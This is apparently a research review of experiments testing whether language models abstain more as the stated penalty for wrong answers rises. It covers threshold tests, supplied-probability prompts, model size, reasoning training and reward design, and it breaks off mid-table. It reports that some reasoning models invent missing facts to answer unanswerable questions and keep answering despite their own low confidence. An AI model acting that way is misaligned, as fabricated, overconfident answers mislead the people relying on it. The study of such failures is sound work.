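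Counting cut-off replies as abstentions can make a flat abstention curve appear to rise. On 100 questions, OLMo 3 Think, a version that reasons at length, had an abstention rate of 35% at t = 0.75 and 38% at t = 0.9. Cut-off replies accounted for 17 and 22 percentage points of those rates. Without them, the rate went from 18% to 16%.

### What a sound test needs

A researcher can detect reversals only by asking the same questions at every threshold, which also makes the overall curve more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise due to the choice of test questions from the noise in a model's replies to a single question. Pairing results by question can greatly reduce the first kind.

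Suppose abstention rises from 40% to 45% on 500 questions. If each threshold uses a different set of 500 questions, the margin of error on that rise is about 6 points either way. If both use the same questions and there are no reversals, the margin is about 2 points. But if, on the same questions, the model newly declines 25% and answers 20% that it previously declined, the margin is almost 6 points. The researcher therefore has to calculate the interval from each question's pair of decisions, as Moon did, rather than from the two overall rates.

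Testing only two thresholds can miss reversals, because a model might answer a question at 0.5, decline it at 0.75 and answer it again at 0.9. Testing more thresholds catches more reversals, but more will also appear by chance. Reporting reversals separately for each pair of thresholds would help, since one between 0.5 and 0.9 is much harder to attribute to noise than one between 0.95 and 0.99.

The questions should be of middling difficulty for the model, so that its chance of being right often falls between the lowest and highest thresholds. On 200 questions from the revised SimpleQA, OLMo 3 declined 88% at t = 0.75 and got all 24 of its answers wrong. A set that hard can show that a model answers too much, but it has few or no questions that the model should answer at one threshold and decline at another.

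A study needs repeated samples at every threshold to show whether the chance of declining a given question rises with the threshold, and Moon drew them only at 0.75. Five replies are also too few to judge one question. If a model declines a question half the time, five replies will include one to four abstentions in 94% of cases. Over hundreds of questions, though, a researcher could randomly reassign each question's replies to the thresholds and recount the reversals. If the real data contain about as many reversals as the shuffled data, the threshold has had no detectable effect.

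The researcher should also check how abstentions were coded against human labels, at each threshold and for each prompt format, and report unfinished replies separately. Moon's random sample covered only one threshold and only replies without the abstention line. Requiring a fixed phrase such as "I abstain" makes coding easier, but the abstention line makes models abstain far more often, so a test that relies on it may measure a different behavior.

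## Whether models apply the threshold when told the probability

When a model's abstention rate stays flat as the threshold rises, the model may estimate its own accuracy poorly, or it may fail to compare that estimate with the threshold. Researchers can test the comparison separately by supplying the probability. If the prompt includes "this answer has a 70% chance of being correct," the model only has to check whether 70% is above the threshold.

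### An answer with a stated chance of being right

Moon ran this test on the 12 versions of small open models, using 50 short factual questions. Each prompt contained a question, the answer that the same model had given when told never to abstain, a stated probability that this answer was correct, and a scoring rule with a threshold. The model had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. The stated probability c was 20%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% or 95%, and the threshold t was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Moon recorded the probability that the model assigned to giving the answer, averaged over both orders of the two options.

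To measure how much the threshold mattered, Moon compared t = 0.5 with t = 0.9. At stated probabilities of 60% to 85%, the rule calls for giving the answer at the lower threshold and abstaining at the higher one. At 20%, 40% and 95%, it calls for the same decision at both. If g(c, t) is the probability of giving the answer, the responsiveness score is

mean of g(c, 0.5) − g(c, 0.9) over c = 60, 70, 80 and 85%, minus the mean of the same difference over c = 20, 40 and 95%.

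A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A high threshold might make a model more cautious in general, and the subtraction removes that effect. A model that became 30 percentage points less likely to answer, whatever the stated probability, would also score 0.

The 12 versions averaged 0.037 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.039), so they were almost as unresponsive when the prompt supplied the probability as when they had to estimate it.

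### Where the models switch

A model can also score low because its decisions are inconsistent. Suppose a model has the correct cutoff at t = 0.5, but when told that an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, it gives that answer only 80% of the time. If its decisions were equally inconsistent at t = 0.9, it would score about 0.22 even with both cutoffs correct. Moon therefore also fitted a curve to each model's decisions at each threshold to find its switching point, the stated probability at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. For a model that follows the rule, the switching point equals the threshold.

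The table lists the released models, and its third column shows how much weight each model gave to the stated probability relative to its own assessment of the answer. A value of 1 means only the stated probability counted, and 0.5 means both counted equally.

| Model | Switching points at t = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | Weight on stated probability | Score with a real question | Score without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
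| OLMo 3 7B | 0.55, 0.64, 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.093 | 0.155 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.40, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.11, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.053 | 0.479 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18, 0.31, 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.043 |

OLMo 3's switching point is nearly right at t = 0.5, but it rises by only 13 percentage points while the threshold rises by 40. At t = 0.9, the model still gives an answer with a stated 68% chance of being correct half the time, and each such answer loses 2.2 points on average at the corresponding penalty of 9. The model also doesn't switch sharply from abstaining to answering. On the fitted curves, it gives an answer with a stated 80% chance about 76% of the time at t = 0.5 and 64% of the time at t = 0.9, whereas following the rule would mean 100% and 0%.

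OLMo 3's switching point was 0.33 without any rule, so adding a rule with t = 0.5 moved it further than raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did. Similarly, stating a rule at all had a larger effect on abstention than changing its threshold did.

Tulu 3's switching points fall as the threshold rises. They are extrapolations, because they lie below 20%, the lowest probability tested. OLMo 2's switching points are nearly meaningless, because its decisions hardly depended on the stated probability.

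### When the model has its own opinion

Moon also ran an abstract version of the test, which replaced the question and answer with a statement that the model was answering a quiz question and had a candidate answer. The average score rose to 0.182. Most of the increase came from the three versions of Tulu 3, which scored 0.30 to 0.51 on the abstract test but 0.03 to 0.05 with a real question.

Tulu 3 can therefore use a threshold to some extent, but not when the prompt includes the question. One reason may be that it then has its own estimate of whether the answer is correct. Moon paired each answer with all seven probabilities, so at most one of them could be accurate. Suppose a model's own estimate is 99% and the prompt says 70%. Averaging the two as log odds gives about 94%, so the model would reasonably give the answer at both t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. Moon's score would count this as a failure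 to respond to the change in threshold.

This explanation doesn't fit OLMo 3, which relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still responded weakly. It also scored only 0.155 in the abstract version, where it had no answer to judge. OLMo 3 is the best evidence that a model can fail at the comparison itself, although the abstract scores are rough because Moon used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold.

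The two-letter format might also have lowered some scores. If a model tends to pick the first option regardless of its content, averaging over both orders pulls its probability of giving the answer toward 50%. That would lower the score and flatten the curve, but it wouldn't move the switching point, so it can't explain why OLMo 3's switching points are so close together.

### The same decision as a gamble

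Larger models do much better when the decision doesn't depend on knowledge. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* applied the scoring rules from its GPQA experiment to a gamble. The model sees four identical boxes, one of which contains a prize, and can open one or walk away. If it opens one, its chance of winning is 25%. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the prompt, with temple doors, game-show curtains or playing cards in place of the boxes.

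| Points for prize, empty box | Expected points from opening | GPT-4o declines | Claude 3.5 Sonnet declines | Gemini 1.5 Pro declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8, −1 | 1.25 | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| 4, −1 | 0.25 | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| 1, −4 | −2.75 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 1, −8 | −5.75 | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| 0, −1 | −0.75 | 99% | 93% | 98% |

These decisions are almost perfect, though the same models had declined no more than 22% of GPQA questions at a ratio of 1 to −8. The models also calculated an expected score in 95 of 100 sampled replies to the gamble, compared with 4 of 100 on GPQA.

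However, the gamble is an easy test. A model could make every decision in the table correctly without using the 25%, by opening a box whenever the prize is larger than the penalty for an empty box. A ratio of 2 to −1 would have revealed this shortcut, because a model using it would open a box even though doing so loses 0.25 points on average. The calculations in the replies are therefore better evidence that these models can combine a probability with a scoring rule than the refusal rates are.

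### Splitting the task into steps

If models can make the decision in isolation, separating it from the rest of the task should help. Wu and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the "stepwise" method, they gave the model the scoring rule in a single prompt and asked it to answer the question, give its confidence, and then decide whether to submit the answer. In "prompt chaining", they used three separate prompts. They first asked only the question, then showed the model its answer and asked for its confidence, and finally showed it the question, answer, confidence and scoring rule and asked whether to submit. The last prompt resembles Moon's test, except that the probability is the model's own estimate.

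The table shows how much each method changed the score on GPQA, compared with a single prompt that stated the rule and allowed refusal. The column headings give the points for a right and a wrong answer.

| Model | Stepwise: 1, −8 | 1, −4 | 4, −1 | 8, −1 | Chained: 1, −8 | 1, −4 | 4, −1 | 8, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +3.16 | +0.30 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
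| GPT-4o mini | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +3.30 | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.75 | −0.42 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +2.09 | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +1.38 | +0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.59 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +2.44 | +0.95 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
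| Mean | +0.04 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +2.16 | +0.58 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

For comparison, stating the rule and allowing refusal had raised the mean score by only 0.19 at 1 to −8 and 0.07 at 1 to −4.

Listing the steps in one prompt helped little. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.42 in the table is also suspect. It comes largely from one of three wordings, which scored −2.15. To score that low at a penalty of 4, the model would have to get at least 54% of the questions wrong, but it got only about 43% wrong when it had to answer everything.

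Separate prompts helped every model when the penalty for wrong answers was high, including on MedQA, where models in several experiments almost never abstained. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's MedQA score rose from 0.147 with no rule to 0.475 with separate prompts, which is equivalent to replacing about 52 wrong answers with refusals. Stating the rule in an ordinary prompt was equivalent to replacing about two. Under the same scoring, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also gained on GPQA, o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23.

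All the models still scored below zero on GPQA when the penalty for errors was high, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. This result doesn't show whether the separate prompts made them respond to the penalty or just made them abstain more regardless of the penalty. The scores suggest that the effect varied by model.

GPT-4o did respond to the penalty. With separate prompts, it scored −1.115 at a penalty of 4 and −0.054 at a penalty of 8. To score that low at a penalty of 4, it must have given wrong answers on at least 28% of the questions. At a penalty of 8, it gave wrong answers on at most 7%, because only about half of its initial answers were right, which limits how many points it could have gained to offset its losses. So it withheld wrong answers on at least another 21% of the questions as the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.89. When it answered and decided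 whether to abstain in one reply, its abstention rate rose by only 2 percentage points between the same two penalties.

GPT-4o's confidence probably explains the abrupt change. The model was right about half the time, and its confidence was off by 31 points on average, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 81%, just above one threshold and well below the other. It would then have been applying the rule correctly to estimates that were much too high. It also calculated an expected score in 98% of these replies, compared with 2% when it worked through the steps in one prompt.

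GPT-4o mini gained even more at 1 to −8, but its results look more like general caution. Its scores of −0.44 and −0.97 at penalties of 4 and 8 could both come from the same decisions, with 10% of the questions answered correctly, 13% answered wrongly and the rest declined. It calculated an expected score in only 10% of its replies. It also lost points when the penalty was small relative to the reward and it should always have answered. At 8 to −1, it declined more than half of the questions, assuming those it declined were about as hard as the rest. Wu and colleagues found that higher refusal rates went with larger losses at these ratios, and they recommend removing the option to refuse when even a blind guess is worthwhile.

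Separate prompts also slightly improved the confidence estimates, so not all of the gain comes from making the decision in isolation. Wu and colleagues passed only the letter of the answer to the confidence prompt because including the model's reasoning made the estimates less accurate. On MMLU, leaving out the reasoning improved the final score in 10 of 12 cases, though often only slightly.

### Acting on the model's own probability

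The stronger models in these tests seem to have less trouble comparing a probability with the threshold than doing so while also answering the question. Moon found a similar gap in two mid-sized open models. On the test with stated probabilities, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, both far above the smaller models' average of 0.037. But when the same two models decided about their own answers with the abstention line in the prompt, their abstention rates rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

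Both models' confidence estimates contained useful information about their accuracy. Moon converted these estimates to realistic probabilities and applied a threshold of 0.75 to them from outside the model. Qwen3-14B then scored about 120 points over 500 questions and Phi-4 about 106, compared with about 52 and 30 when the models made their own decisions at the same threshold with the abstention line. But the conversion relied on correct answers to other questions, which the models didn't have. Without it, a model may rate most of its answers as either nearly certain or almost certainly wrong, and would then have little reason to change its decisions between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Qwen3-14B reported at least 90% confidence in 87% of its answers, and Phi-4 in 95%. The gap in points therefore shows that the ability to use a supplied probability isn't enough, but it doesn't establish that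 these models ignore their own probabilities. The scores of 0.46 and 0.31 also come from only 20 questions each.

Some larger models compare their own confidence with a threshold, but imprecisely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* prompted four models to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be correct, and to decline to answer if the estimate was below a threshold. The researchers measured each model's confidence beforehand and calculated how many points the threshold had to rise to offset one extra point of confidence. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1. DeepSeek came close at 1.05, while Gemma 3 27B scored 0.66, Qwen 80B 1.49 and GPT-4o 1.80.

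GPT-4o also had a strong general tendency to abstain. When it was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. At 60% confidence, the same formula puts this point at a threshold of only about 10%, which helps explain why GPT-4o abstained on nearly half of the questions at a 10% threshold. It also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining, as the threshold had to rise by about 86 points to move its chance of abstaining on a question from 20% to 80%.

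Even this imprecise comparison depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other three models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows only that it can respond to a threshold under a favorable prompt.

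## How model size and reasoning training change the response

Larger models are better at using a probability given in the prompt, so they may also respond better to penalties on ordinary questions. Reasoning training might also help, since a model that works through a question before answering has more opportunity to detect its own uncertainty.

A test of either idea has to measure how much a model's abstention rate changes as the threshold rises (its slope) separately from the rate at any one threshold (its level) and from the model's score, which also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose two models answer every question at every threshold, one with 60% accuracy and the other with 90%. At t = 0.75, the first scores −0.6 and the second +0.6, but both have a slope of zero.

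### Larger models in the same family

Moon tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on the same short factual questions. The table gives abstention rates without the abstention line. The last column shows the share of answers that are right, calculated by rearranging the score formula to get t + (1 − t) × score/coverage.

| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Score at t = 0.75 | Answers right at t = 0.75 |
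|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 5% | 6% | 5% | −0.80 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% | +0.33 | 88% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% | −0.23 | 56% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% | −0.07 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 8% | 6% | 5% | −0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% | −0.50 | 60% |

The larger model scored higher in every family, but none of the three larger models abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.5. With the abstention line, their abstention rates rose by 0.6, 0.8 and 3.4 percentage points.

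OLMo 2 improved the most with size. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the 7B model answered about 51% of the questions correctly and 44% wrongly, while the 32B model answered about 56% correctly and 8% wrongly, so most of the gain came from giving fewer wrong answers. The 32B model's abstention rate rose from 6% to 40% when the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5, then stayed about the same at higher thresholds, which shows that it responded to the presence of a rule and not to the number in it.

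A model like this scores well at some thresholds and badly at others. If OLMo 2 32B still got 88% of its answers right at t = 0.9, it would score about −0.13 there, because 88% is below the threshold. This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for its score at t = 0.75 is consistent with 84% to 91% of its answers being right, so it might just break even at 0.9.

The other comparisons are weaker because OLMo 3.1 is a later version of OLMo 3 as well as a larger one, and because Moon ran both 32B models in 8 bits, a compressed form that saves memory. Compressing OLMo 3 7B this way lowered its abstention rate by 3.2 points and its score by about 0.1, so changes of a few points in the 32B rows mean little. The compression can't explain OLMo 2's score gain of more than a full point.

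*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* makes a similar comparison for commercial models, using a larger and a smaller model from each of three developers. The table shows how much each model's score on GPQA improved when the prompt stated the scoring rule and allowed refusal.

| Developer | Larger model, 1 to −8 | Smaller model, 1 to −8 | Larger model, 1 to −4 | Smaller model, 1 to −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
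| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini) | +0.13 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Haiku) | +0.38 | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Flash) | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.06 |

The larger model gained more in five of the six comparisons, even though the smaller models made more errors and so had more to gain by refusing. But the gains are small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 0.38 is equivalent to withholding wrong answers on about 5% of the questions, and the prompt's wording could explain some of these differences.

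Size had even less effect in a test with no penalties. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models abstain on questions they can't properly answer, such as those with a false premise or missing information. It compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters across 20 datasets and found that size had almost no effect on the average share of these questions that the models declined.

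### Small open models beside frontier models

The largest difference in how abstention changes with the threshold is between small open models and the frontier models in the case study by Kalai and colleagues. The frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon gave four small models the same rule on the revised SimpleQA questions. As t rose from 0.75 to 0.9, abstention increased by 1.5 percentage points for both OLMo 2 and SmolLM3, and fell by 1.5 points for OLMo 3 and 3 points for Tulu 3. The 95% intervals rule out an increase of more than 4 points for any of the four.

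But these questions left little room for the small models' abstention rates to rise. With no rule stated, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 got only 6% right, so under the rule they could answer at most 0.06/0.75, or 8%, of the questions at t = 0.75. As t increased further, their abstention rate could rise by at most 8 points, compared with up to 67 points for a model that gets half the questions right, as GPT-5 did.

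The small models' clearer failure was that they abstained too rarely. At t = 0.75, OLMo 2 abstained on 11% of the questions and SmolLM3 on 18%, though the rule required more than 90%. OLMo 3 abstained on 88%, which was close to the right rate.

The comparison also doesn't control for the studies' different versions of SimpleQA and different grading models, or for differences in training between the frontier models and the small ones. It's unclear which OpenAI model Kalai and colleagues tested, because the published results name GPT-5 but *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the study's code, lists GPT-5.2.

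Results from models between these extremes are inconclusive. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B, probably the smallest of the four models, barely responded to a stated threshold until the researchers reworded its prompt. This is consistent with size helping, but the four models came from four different developers, so something other than size may explain the difference.

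### Reasoning versions of OLMo 3

Moon also tested two reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B, Think and RL-Zero General. Think was trained to reason at length before replying, and RL-Zero General was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Moon compared each with OLMo 3 Instruct, the ordinary released model, on the same questions.

The number of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the published abstention rates and scores. At t = 0.75, for instance, Think answered 65 of 100 questions and its total score was −43. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it must have answered 38 correctly and 27 incorrectly.

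| Model | Questions | Abstention with no rule | Right, wrong, abstained at t = 0.75 | Score | Right, wrong, abstained at t = 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 100 | 21% | 38, 27, 35 | −0.43 | 36, 26, 38 | −1.98 |
| Instruct | same 100 | 11% | 16, 15, 69 | −0.29 | 16, 11, 73 | −0.83 |
| RL-Zero | 200 | 18% | 84, 77, 39 | −0.73 | 89, 79, 32 | −3.11 |
| Instruct | same 200 | 14% | 39, 21, 140 | −0.12 | 38, 18, 144 | −0.62 |

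Think abstained more when the prompt stated a rule, but no more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75. Excluding unfinished replies, its abstention rate was 3% with no rule, 18% at t = 0.75 and 16% at t = 0.9. Many of the recorded abstentions were unfinished replies, and including them makes the rate seem to rise steadily. With a rule, Think still abstained far less than Instruct did.

RL-Zero abstained at rates of 18%, 20% and 16%, so it did not clearly respond even to the presence of a rule. Almost none of its abstentions were explicit. At t = 0.75, the grading model counted 20% of its replies as abstentions, but the keyword rule counted only 1%.

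Both reasoning models scored lower than Instruct but gave more than twice as many right answers. Their extra answers would raise the score only if the penalty were low enough. At t = 0.75, Think gave 22 more right answers than Instruct and 12 more wrong ones, which would gain points at any penalty below about 1.8. RL-Zero gave 45 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones, which would lose points even at a penalty of 1. Reasoning training may not be the only cause of these differences, because the developers also trained Instruct on different data.

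Reasoning also made average word probability, a common sign of uncertainty, useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Moon measured how often a right answer had a higher average than a wrong one. This happened 89% of the time for the base model's short answers, but 45% for Think and 55% for RL-Zero, which is close to chance. This is probably because once a model has settled on an answer in its reasoning, it repeats that answer with high probability whether or not it is right. The confidence that a reasoning model states in words may be more informative.

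### DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking

RiskEval, the test in which models see a penalty and state their confidence, included DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results at penalties of 10 or more.

| Question set | Thinking | Stated confidence | Ranking measure | Policy consistency | Normalized utility | Normalized utility if it had followed its confidence |
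|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | 0.847 | 0.133 | 0.181 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | 0.761 | 0.429 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 0.892 | 0.879 | 0.241 | −0.178 | −0.001 |
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 0.826 | 0.895 | 0.160 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GSM8K | No | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.783 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

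The ranking measure shows how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as answers are discarded one by one, starting with the least confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, the measure rose from 0.133 to 0.429 with thinking.

Part of that rise comes from better answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, discarding answers would leave accuracy unchanged, and the measure would equal the model's accuracy. Average confidence minus the published calibration error gives an accuracy of roughly 11% without thinking and 29% with it, which accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.30 increase. The rest suggests that the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in thinking mode.

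The model didn't act on that better information. Policy consistency, the share of decisions that match the model's stated confidence, was lower with thinking on all three question sets. This doesn't necessarily mean its decisions got worse. With thinking, the model stated lower confidence, so it should have abstained more often under the rule, but it still answered almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, it correctly abstained, judged by its own stated confidence, on at most 12% of the questions. Its utility improved mainly because more of its answers were right.

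Two other reasoning models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded just as weakly on GPQA. With no rule in the prompt, both got about 70% of the questions right, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, maximizing the expected score therefore meant declining at least 21% of the questions. Stating the rule changed o3-mini's score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. DeepSeek-R1's gain equals the effect of withholding about 15 wrong answers across 448 questions, and random variation between runs could explain much of it. At a penalty of 4, neither score changed by more than 0.04.

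Both models scored far higher than GPT-4o's −3.21 at the larger penalty, almost entirely because they were more accurate, so the scores are not good evidence that reasoning made them more careful. The paper gives no refusal rates for these two models, so it is unknown how much their abstention changes as the penalty rises.

Two of the results for these models are probably errors. When a single prompt listed the steps of answering, estimating confidence and deciding, o3-mini scored −2.74 and DeepSeek-R1 −2.72 at a penalty of 4, close to the −2.75 average for guessing blindly among four options. Both models normally get 70% right, and both scored better with the same method at a penalty of 8, so they are unlikely to have dropped to chance level. A fault in the prompt or in extracting the answers seems more likely.

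### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench provides the best-known evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair have the same size and original training. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average on questions where they should have abstained.

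The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Kirichenko and colleagues created unanswerable questions in these subjects by removing the background from existing problems, leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it answered more of the answerable problems correctly but abstained equally or less often on unanswerable ones. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

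The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In RiskEval, DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode likewise reported lower confidence but kept answering.

These studies can't measure how abstention changes with the penalty, however. If a question has no right answer, any definite answer has almost no chance of being correct, so a model should abstain at every threshold above zero. A model could be very good at spotting such questions and still ignore the difference between a penalty of 3 and a penalty of 9, or it could respond to that difference but be bad at spotting the questions. The measurements are also imprecise, since the model that classified the replies agreed with human labels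 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from rewarding correct final answers, not from reasoning itself. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstain more on questions with missing information when the reward favors efficient reasoning. In the same paper, people took about as long to recognize unanswerable tasks as to solve answerable ones, which suggests that good abstention doesn't require unusually long deliberation.

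### From supervised tuning to release

Moon tested three versions of each small model, and comparing them shows what each stage of training changed. For all but SmolLM3, the last stage before release was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table shows abstention and score at t = 0.75 without the abstention line.

| Model | After example replies | After comparisons | Released model |
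|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48%, −0.79 | 70%, −0.28 | 70%, −0.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5%, −0.58 | 6%, −0.42 | 5%, −0.48 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3%, −0.92 | 3%, −0.80 | 5%, −0.80 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7%, −1.08 | 12%, −0.94 | 10%, −0.88 |

OLMo 3 abstained much more often after it was trained on comparisons. Its wrong answers fell from about 33% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from about 19% to 16%, so most of the answers it stopped giving were wrong. The last training stage had little further effect. The other three models' abstention rates barely changed at any stage, so a large increase isn't a general effect of this kind of training.

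No training stage made abstention respond clearly to the threshold t. With the abstention line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by between −5.8 and +2.4 percentage points across all 12 model versions. Training did change OLMo 3's overall abstention rate and the scores of all four models.

Training on comparisons also made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The average probability they gave to their chosen option, minus their accuracy, rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Their probabilities became more extreme, but they ranked their answers in nearly the same order. This could flatten a model's response to the threshold, because fewer of its probabilities would fall between 0.5 and 0.9. But the models were unresponsive before this stage, so training on comparisons can't be the main cause.

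The effect of the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, seems to depend on the questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it made Tulu 3 abstain less on questions it should decline. On Moon's answerable questions, with the abstention line and t = 0.75, Tulu 3's explicit abstention rate fell from 92% after the first stage to 70% after the second, which trains on comparisons, then rose to 76% after the final stage.

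### Abstention levels in models from 2026

Newer models still differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, two OpenAI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, abstained on 0.2% and 0.0% of questions, while a third, ChatGPT Astra, abstained on 63%. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, and the Claude models on 36% to 49%.

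These figures show only how often each model abstained, because the test didn't vary a penalty for wrong answers. ChatGPT Astra might abstain on 63% of the questions at every penalty, and Sol might abstain far more often if a prompt stated a large penalty.

A model that abstains often doesn't necessarily abstain on the right questions either. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only good choice, abstention rose by just 5 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 11 points, for ChatGPT Astra, which still picked a wrong option about a quarter of the time. Sol and Terra kept answering nearly every question.

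*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) found a similar spread among eleven models. When the researchers deleted the right option and told the models they could answer "none", the models picked a wrong option on 12% to 97.5% of the questions, depending on the model. The subject also mattered. In a harder format, where several questions shared one pool of possible answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% of the unanswerable questions about long stories and articles, 38% of those on GPQA and 54% of those in a medical test with images. It had the lowest rate on every test, while the Qwen models answered at least 90% of the unanswerable questions on each test.

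## Whether training can make abstention follow the stated penalty

Telling a model the penalty often changes its abstention rate too little or not at all, so several groups have tried to train models to adjust it. Most use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, whereas the usual reward treats abstaining like a wrong answer.

This reward favors answering only when the model's chance of being right, p, is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). But if the penalty L stays the same throughout training, the model learns only one level of caution. With L fixed at 1, the reward favors answering whenever p is above 0.5, so training gives the model no incentive to learn what a different number in the prompt would mean. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model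 trained with a penalty of 1 barely changed its abstention rate when given stated thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Separate models for separate penalties

One way to get several levels of caution is to train several models. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In each puzzle, the model had to work out which of five to seven people were knights. About a third of the puzzles were hard, with more complicated statements.

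| Training penalty L | Threshold t | Abstention on easy puzzles | Abstention on hard puzzles | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | near 0% | near 0% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.5 | about 10% | about 60% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 5–10% | 60–95% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 5–10% | 60–95% | above 97% |
| 10 | 0.91 | about 10% | above 95% | above 99% |
| 20 | 0.95 | nearly all | nearly all | – |

Models trained at penalties from 1 to 10 kept answering about nine in ten easy puzzles and declined most of the hard ones. The model trained at a penalty of 20 stopped answering any puzzles, although it could have scored higher by answering some. When a wrong answer loses 20 points, the model trained at a penalty of 10 averages 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for never answering.

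Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. They tested the medical models on MedQA as well, without training on it. The table gives abstention rates.

| Training penalty L | Mathematics | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
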